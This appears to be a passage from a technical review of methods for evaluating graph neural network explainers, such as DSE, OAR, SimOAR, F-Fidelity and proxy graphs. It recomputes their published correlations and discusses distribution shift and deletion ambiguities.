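Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and reversed ones give −1. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 15 pairs of explainers each method put in the same order as the reference.

| Dataset | Reference | DSE | Removal | Pairs in the right order: DSE | Pairs in the right order: removal |
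|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR3 | Precision | 0.943 | 0.011 | 14 | – |
| MNIST superpixels | Precision | 0.943 | −0.142 | 14 | 7 |
| Graph-SST2 | Volunteers | 0.714 | 0.657 | 12 | 12 |

A correlation of 0.943 means the rankings differ by one swap of adjacent explainers. On TR3, DSE ranked GNNExplainer just ahead of Screener, while precision reversed them. On MNIST superpixels, DSE swapped SA and Grad-CAM. The removal test gave practically the same score to every explainer on TR3, so there is no real ranking to compare. Six ranks without ties can't produce a correlation of 0.011, so the value must depend on how Wu and colleagues handled the ties.

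Six explainers can be ordered in 720 ways, and only six of these orders agree with the reference at 0.943 or better. A random ranking would reach that level less than 1 percent of the time, so DSE's results on TR3 and MNIST superpixels are probably not luck. But a random ranking would reach 0.714 about 7 percent of the time, so a result of 0.714 is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

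On Graph-SST2, the difference between 0.714 and 0.657 is much too small to support Wu and colleagues' claim of a significant improvement over removal. The two methods tie when the results are counted by pairs.

The result on MNIST superpixels is also more fragile than the correlation suggests. The explainers' precision ranged from 2 to 58 percent, but their DSE scores ranged only from 10.77 to 12.27 percent. CXPlain beat PGM-Explainer by 0.01 percentage points, and SA beat Screener by 0.02. If both pairs had been ranked in the opposite order, the correlation would have been 0.771. Wu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs.

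### The volunteers

Each of the 70 volunteers answered ten questions about film reviews drawn from a pool of 32. Each question showed a review, its sentiment and several explanations as graphs, with darker colours for more important features. The volunteers chose the explanation or explanations they thought best. The average scores ranged from 1.68 for PGM-Explainer to 6.42 for Screener.

The instructions told the volunteers that a good explanation is concise and informative, and is the rational cause of the sentiment. In the example provided, the best explanation of a negative review was the one that highlighted "ordeal". The volunteers were therefore judging which words make a review negative for a reader, so a correct evaluation of the classifier could differ from their judgements.

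### Single explanations

Someone deciding whether to trust the explanation of one prediction needs more than a good ranking of explainers. Wu and colleagues also calculated, for each explainer, the correlation between precision and importance across individual graphs. Under removal, the correlation was negative in most cases. The largest improvement was for GNNExplainer on MNIST superpixels, where the correlation rose from −0.11 under removal to 0.17 under DSE.

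A correlation of 0.17 is still weak. If precision and importance were jointly normally distributed, the explanation with the higher precision would get the higher DSE score in only about 55 percent of pairs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining correlations are weak and attribute this to the limits of CVGAE.

The rankings may look so much better because each explainer's score is averaged over many graphs, so most of the noise cancels and small systematic differences become visible. DSE may therefore be useful for comparing explainers on a large dataset even though it is a poor guide to any one explanation.

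### A rival method

Fang and colleagues tested DSE again in 2023, together with removal and two methods of their own. Their main method, OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR), starts from the smallest number of edges outside the explanation that must change before the model predicts another class. If the explanation contains everything that matters, this number should be large. But it is hard to compute, and for a very good explanation there may be no change that works.

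Fang and colleagues therefore fix the number of changes and measure how well the prediction survives:

1. Train a VGAE on the dataset, so that it can estimate how unusual a graph is.
2. Keep the explanation fixed and delete a set number of the other edges at random. Repeat this many times.
3. Feed each of the resulting graphs to the target model and record the probability of the originally predicted class.
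4. Feed each graph to the VGAE and record its reconstruction loss L, which tends to be high for graphs unlike the training data.
5. Average the probabilities, giving each graph a weight proportional to 1/L.

The score is:

OAR = Σ_i w_i f_c(G′_i), where w_i = (1/L_i) / Σ_j (1/L_j)

Here c is the predicted class and G′_i is the i-th perturbed graph. Suppose there are two perturbed graphs, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and losses of 1 and 3. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.75.

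The simplified version, SimOAR, drops the VGAE, deletes only a small share of the edges and takes the plain average, which would be 0.6 in this example. Fang and colleagues found that graphs with the same number of deletions usually have similar losses, which suggests that the weights often make little difference. Training the VGAE took 94 percent of OAR's running time on MNIST superpixels.

Neither version adds anything to the graph, so neither can supply evidence missing from the explanation, as a generator does when it adds an amino group to chlorine. But the original evidence can remain after the deletions. For example, suppose a TR3 graph has 26 edges, six of them in the house, and an explanation consists of four tree edges. If SimOAR deletes three of the other 22 edges, the whole house remains in 36 percent of the perturbed graphs. The useless explanation therefore scores at least 0.36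 if the model always recognises an intact house. With one deletion, it would score at least 0.73. Deleting more edges separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly, but makes the graphs less like the training data.

### The retest

Fang and colleagues ran DSE, using its public code, on TR3, MNIST superpixels, BA3 (another synthetic dataset with planted motifs) and a dataset of mutagenic molecules that they call MUTAG. They kept four of the original explainers and replaced PGM-Explainer and Screener with PGExplainer and ReFine, which both learn from many graphs before explaining one. They used recall, the share of the ground-truth edges that the explainer found, as the reference.

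They describe their measure of agreement as a Kendall correlation, which normally runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated rankings. The printed ranks show that it is actually the share of the 15 pairs in the same order as the reference. On TR3, for example, DSE orders 11 pairs correctly, which gives the reported 0.73. A random ranking would average 0.5 on this scale, so a score of 0.20 is much worse than chance. The printed formula also mistakenly divides by n(n + 1) instead of n(n − 1), so even a perfect ranking would score only 0.71 under it.

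Some printed ranks also contradict the scores beside them. Under DSE on MNIST superpixels, SA scores 30.37 and PGExplainer 28.45, but the table ranks PGExplainer first. Where recalculating from the average scores changes a result, the new value is in parentheses.

| Dataset | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 (0.67) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
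| MNIST superpixels | 0.33 (0.27) | 0.20 (0.27) | 0.93 (0.87) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| MUTAG | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

After these corrections, DSE orders 36 of the 60 pairs correctly and removal orders 35, while guessing would order about 30 correctly. OAR orders 57 correctly and SimOAR 54. In this test, completing the graphs with CVGAE was hardly better than leaving them incomplete.

This result differs greatly from the first study, where DSE ordered 14 of 15 pairs correctly on both TR3 and MNIST superpixels. The change is clearest for GNNExplainer on MNIST superpixels. Its explanations were the best according to the reference in both studies, but DSE ranked it first in the first study and last in the second.

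The target models may be part of the reason. With removal, every explainer scored about 33 percent on TR3 when Wu and colleagues' classifier was the target, but between 48 and 79 percent with the different type of network that Fang and colleagues trained. Their network evidently responded to differences between fragments, so a generator had less to correct. The explainers also differed, and perhaps the trained generator did too, but no experiment separates these causes.

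Fang and colleagues also compared OAR with GEF, an older faithfulness measure that does not account for distribution shift. GEF scored 0.73 on BA3 and TR3, 0.80 on MUTAG and 0.93 on MNIST superpixels. Although GEF uses no generator, it matched DSE on the two synthetic datasets and beat it on the other two.

OAR's lead calls for some caution because its developers ran the comparison and chose the datasets, explainers and settings, such as the number of deleted edges. Three of them had also helped develop DSE, so they had less reason to treat it unfairly.

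In another experiment, which doesn't depend on a particular set of explainers, they sampled connected subgraphs with a chosen share of ground-truth edges and checked whether the evaluation scores rose with that share. OAR and SimOAR scores mostly did. Among subgraphs that contained most of the ground truth, the scores from removal and DSE tended to fall as the share increased.

The results for individual explanations were weaker for every method. On four datasets where the model classifies single nodes, OAR's agreement with recall ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, DSE's from 0.34 to 0.41 and removal's from 0.30 to 0.41. If these are also shares of correctly ordered pairs, OAR did about as well as guessing and the other two did worse. However, ties in recall could have lowered all the figures, so only the comparison between methods is reliable.

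### Neither study varied the generator

Wu and colleagues scored four generators but ranked the explainers with only one of them, CVGAE. Fang and colleagues used only DSE's generator. Nobody has reported whether the rankings would get worse with VGAE or with random completion, so there is no direct evidence that a generator with better validity or fidelity gives better rankings.

Comparing the three datasets gives little evidence about whether better fidelity leads to better judgements of explanations. CVGAE has by far its best fidelity on Graph-SST2, at 0.057, but that is where DSE agrees least with the reference. On MNIST superpixels, CVGAE's fidelity of 0.910 is no better than that of a constant prediction, yet DSE's ranking is almost perfect. A poor fidelity score can therefore accompany a good ranking, but the datasets differ in classifier, fidelity floor and kind of reference, so the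 comparison doesn't show that fidelity is irrelevant.

### Fidelity and attribution error in simulations

The closest evidence in favour of fidelity comes from tables. Olsen and colleagues simulated data with eight features that followed a known normal distribution. They could therefore draw missing features from the correct distribution and calculate the true Shapley values almost exactly. They then applied about twenty estimation methods, including generators and regression models, and measured each method's average error:

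MAE = average of |φ_true − φ_estimated| over 250 test cases and 8 features

Here φ is a feature's Shapley value. This error rose roughly linearly with the score that Wu and colleagues call fidelity. The two measures gave very similar, though not identical, rankings of the methods.

We should expect some relation between a method's fidelity score and its errors in the Shapley values. If a method halves all its errors in the average predictions, its errors in the Shapley values also halve, and the part of its fidelity score above the floor falls to a quarter. The relation in that case is a curve, but it can look straight over the range that a set of methods covers.

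DSE's importance score is an average prediction, so fidelity should be even more directly relevant to it. But CVGAE's fidelity may be a less reliable guide to its errors than fidelity was in the simulations. The simulations scored the methods on the same combinations of known features that determine the Shapley values, whereas Wu and colleagues scored CVGAE on random subgraphs, not on the ones that explainers choose. CVGAE's encoder also has access to the missing features, which the methods in the simulations did not.

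### When a better generator makes the test less informative

Menadjiev and colleagues, who developed the time-series explainer GRAIL, warn that a better generator can have a drawback. They measured each explainer's faithfulness once by replacing parts of the signal with realistic content from a generator, and once by replacing them with cruder content that ignores the data distribution. The table compares GRAIL, which uses the generator to build its explanations, with two methods that use crude replacement.

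| Method | Synthetic signals: realistic | Synthetic signals: crude | Heart signals: realistic | Heart signals: crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| C-SHAP | −0.397 | 0.484 | 0.659 | 0.402 |
| GS-SHAP | −0.361 | 0.525 | 0.453 | 0.335 |

On the synthetic signals, changing the type of replacement reverses the ranking of the methods. Each method does well when the test removes evidence the same way the method does, which Menadjiev and colleagues call "teaching to the test". On the heart signals, GRAIL wins clearly with realistic replacement and roughly ties with crude replacement. The heart results are better evidence for GRAIL, because it does much better on one test without doing much worse on the other.

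The comparison is useful only if the two kinds of replacement differ. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that as learned generators become more flexible, their output increasingly resembles crude splicing. A more flexible generator could raise the measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast that makes the measurement meaningful.

Their own results support only part of this warning. When they replaced the default generator with a variational autoencoder, performance improved under crude replacement and fell slightly under realistic replacement, which brought the results of the two tests closer together. The experiment had no independent ranking of the explainers, so it can't show which generator gave better judgements.

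GNNExplainer may have benefited from the same effect in the retest of DSE. It looks for edges that preserve the prediction when the rest are masked, which is close to what the removal test measures. It ranked first on BA3 and TR3 by the removal test, but third and fourth by recall.

### Fine-tuning the model instead of completing the input

Several newer methods don't use a generator. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the target model on inputs with random parts removed, so that it learns to handle gaps. Because the gaps are random, they can't favour any explainer. The researchers then remove a random portion of the explanation and measure how much accuracy falls. They do the same with the rest of the input, where accuracy should fall only slightly if the explanation is good.

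The test never removes more of an input at once than the copy's fine-tuning did. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 100 of 1,000 pixels and an explanation covers 400, the test removes at most a quarter of the explanation at a time.

To test whether the scores were right, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explainer's output, producing six versions whose correct order they knew. They compared F-Fidelity with ordinary removal, with ROAR, which retrains the model after removing what an explainer selected, and with R-Fidelity, which removes random portions without changing the model. The table gives each method's Spearman correlation with the correct order when the test removes parts of the explanation. The signs are reversed from the paper's, so 1 is a perfect result.

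| Data and original explainer | Removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor data, Integrated Gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
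| SST-2 film reviews, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity has the best or joint best result in every row. For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, it is the only method that doesn't tend to rank the noisier explanations higher.

DSE, however, keeps the explanation and replaces the rest. In the corresponding version of this experiment, ordinary removal recovered the correct order perfectly on both image datasets and on the film reviews. It did badly only on the boiler data, where it scored 0.22, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity. The film review result is consistent with the one for Graph-SST2, which uses the same collection of reviews and on which DSE had almost no advantage over removal.

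These experiments are easier than comparing real explainers, because added noise makes an explanation worse in a simple way. They also include no graphs. Like retraining, F-Fidelity has the drawback of testing a changed model.

R-Fidelity avoids that drawback and was designed for graphs. When it keeps the explanation and deletes a random portion of the rest, it does almost the same thing as SimOAR. Its good results on images therefore give SimOAR's approach some independent support.

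### Perturbing the rest of the real graph

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, still use a generator, but for a smaller task. One autoencoder reconstructs the explanation, a variational autoencoder produces an altered version of the edges that the explanation left out, and the two outputs are combined into a "proxy graph". The rest of the graph is therefore derived from the real input, whereas DSE relies on its generator to create it.

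The score is the plain average of the model's predictions over these graphs, as in the simplified DSE formula. But Chen and colleagues use it to train an explainer, not to grade existing ones. They report more accurate explanations on several real-world datasets, which suggests that the predictions on proxy graphs are a useful training signal. This result doesn't show that proxy graphs would rank other explainers correctly. If researchers used proxy graphs for ranking, an explainer trained on them would have the same kind of advantage that GRAIL has under realistic replacement.

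### Deletion has its own ambiguities

When a method deletes edges, its results still depend on how it defines deletion. Di Mauro and colleagues compared deleting an edge with blocking only its message. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network, each procedure gave a better score to the ranking built with it than to the ranking built with the other. When they used both procedures to score the same rankings from GNNExplainer, the scores differed in seven of the 11 combinations.

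The problem doesn't affect graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which simply add up the incoming messages, so both procedures give the same prediction. Fang and colleagues used GINs for BA3, TR3 and MUTAG, so it probably didn't affect SimOAR's results there. It could affect networks that use attention, such as Wu and colleagues' classifier for Graph-SST2.

Ordinary removal remains common despite these alternatives. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) found that most evaluations of graph explanations still use removal-based scores, often without addressing distribution shift. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) reports such scores but uses them only to compare methods under the same procedure. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) found these scores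 unstable in some experiments and relies mainly on human-annotated explanations instead.
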